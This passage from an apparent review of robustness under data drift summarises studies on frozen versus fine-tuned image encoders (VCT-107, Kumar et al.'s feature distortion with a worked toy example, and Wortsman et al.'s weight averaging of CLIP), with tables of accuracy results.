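Strong pretraining does not prevent decay on ordinary photographs. In *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues (2025) introduced VCT-107, a dataset of 951,176 Flickr images of 107 kinds of object, plant and animal, divided into five two-year periods from 2007–2008 to 2019–2020. They trained a linear layer on frozen features from one period, with 200 images per class, and tested it on all five.

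| Frozen encoder | Pretraining data | Largest drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 9.0% |
| DINOv2 | curated images without labels | 7.2% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, a larger set | 6.7% |
| CLIP (ViT-B) | images with captions | 5.5% |

These drops include tests on periods both before and after the training data, so they don't strictly measure decay. Accuracy generally fell more when the training and test periods were further apart. It fell most for human-made objects such as cars and laptops, and least for animals and plants.

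Pretraining reduced variation between periods. A small residual network trained from scratch on the Flickr images varied most, and the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet varied less. The age of the pretraining data does not fully explain the differences between encoders. ImageNet's photographs are from around 2010 or earlier, yet the encoder pretrained on the larger ImageNet set had a slightly smaller drop than DINOv2, which was released in 2023. The researchers had also used DINOv2 to sort the images into clusters for labelling, which may have favoured images that DINOv2 groups well.

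When the amount of labelled data varied, the more accurate model again lost more accuracy over time but stayed ahead. With 200 images per class, the classifier layer on DINOv2 lost an average of 3.8% on periods other than the one it was trained on, compared with 2.0% with 20 images per class. But using 20 images instead of 200 lowered accuracy by 5.2% on the training period and by 3.3% on the others.

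### Freezing compared with fine-tuning

Holzinger and Colletti's frozen image encoders differ in architecture and size, as well as pretraining, from the networks they trained on the portraits. Isolating the effect of freezing requires comparing a frozen encoder with a fine-tuned version of the same encoder. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison on ten changes in image data. These include changes of region, style and subtype, such as training on black bears and testing on polar bears, but none is a change over years.

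| Training method | Average accuracy, original data | Average accuracy, changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on a frozen encoder | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear layer first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning scored about two points higher than the frozen encoder on the original data but seven points lower on the changed data. To see how this can happen, suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has already found exactly this feature, but x₂ is always zero in the new training data.

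1. The model's output is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). After pretraining, b₁ and b₂ are both 1. The final layer's weight v starts at 0.
2. If the encoder is frozen, training only changes v. It rises to 1, which gives the correct answer on all data, including later data where x₂ varies.
3. With fine-tuning, training changes v and b₁ together. It leaves b₂ at 1, because x₂ is always zero and so has no effect on the error.
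4. With very small training steps, v² and b₁² grow by equal amounts. Training stops when v·b₁ = 1, which happens at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27.
5. The fine-tuned model's output is then x₁ + 0.79x₂. It is perfect on the training data but wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training the linear layer first brings v to 1 before fine-tuning begins, so no error remains to correct and the feature stays intact. This is why their two-stage method can combine the advantages of linear probing and fine-tuning.

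Freezing was better only when the change was large. On the two test sets designed to resemble the original data most closely, fine-tuning beat freezing by 92.3% to 82.7% and by 71.5% to 69.7%. The theory also assumes that the pretrained features suit the changed data, which is most likely if the pretraining data already covered it. An encoder pretrained before a new fashion or product appeared may lack the features needed to recognise it, and freezing would then prevent the encoder from learning them.

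### Averaging the weights

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) presents another way to keep the benefits of both. CLIP can classify images without any further training by matching them to captions that name the classes. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, then averaged each weight's values from before and after fine-tuning. They tested the averaged model on ImageNet and on five related datasets, including sketches and unusual photographs.

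| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of the five other sets |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Only the final layer trained | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the original and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model was the most accurate in both columns, so improving accuracy did not have to reduce robustness, as it usually does. Wortsman and colleagues found that when they trained only the final layer, the original and trained models made different mistakes. The original tended to be more confident on the changed images and the trained model on ImageNet, so combining them could use each model where it was stronger.

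Later researchers built on the method. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) combined it with a different way of fine-tuning CLIP. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged early and late versions of language models to keep their answers to mathematics problems varied without losing first-attempt accuracy. Neither paper is about drift over years. The closest evidence is from Wild-Time, where averaging weights reached during training gave the best result on the portraits but no gain on the satellite images.

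Wortsman and colleagues also compared two fine-tuning runs that differed only in learning rate, the size of the training steps. The runs scored within 0.3 points of each other on held-out ImageNet images but differed by as much as 8 points on the changed images, so a developer could not have known from ImageNet accuracy alone which run would hold up better.
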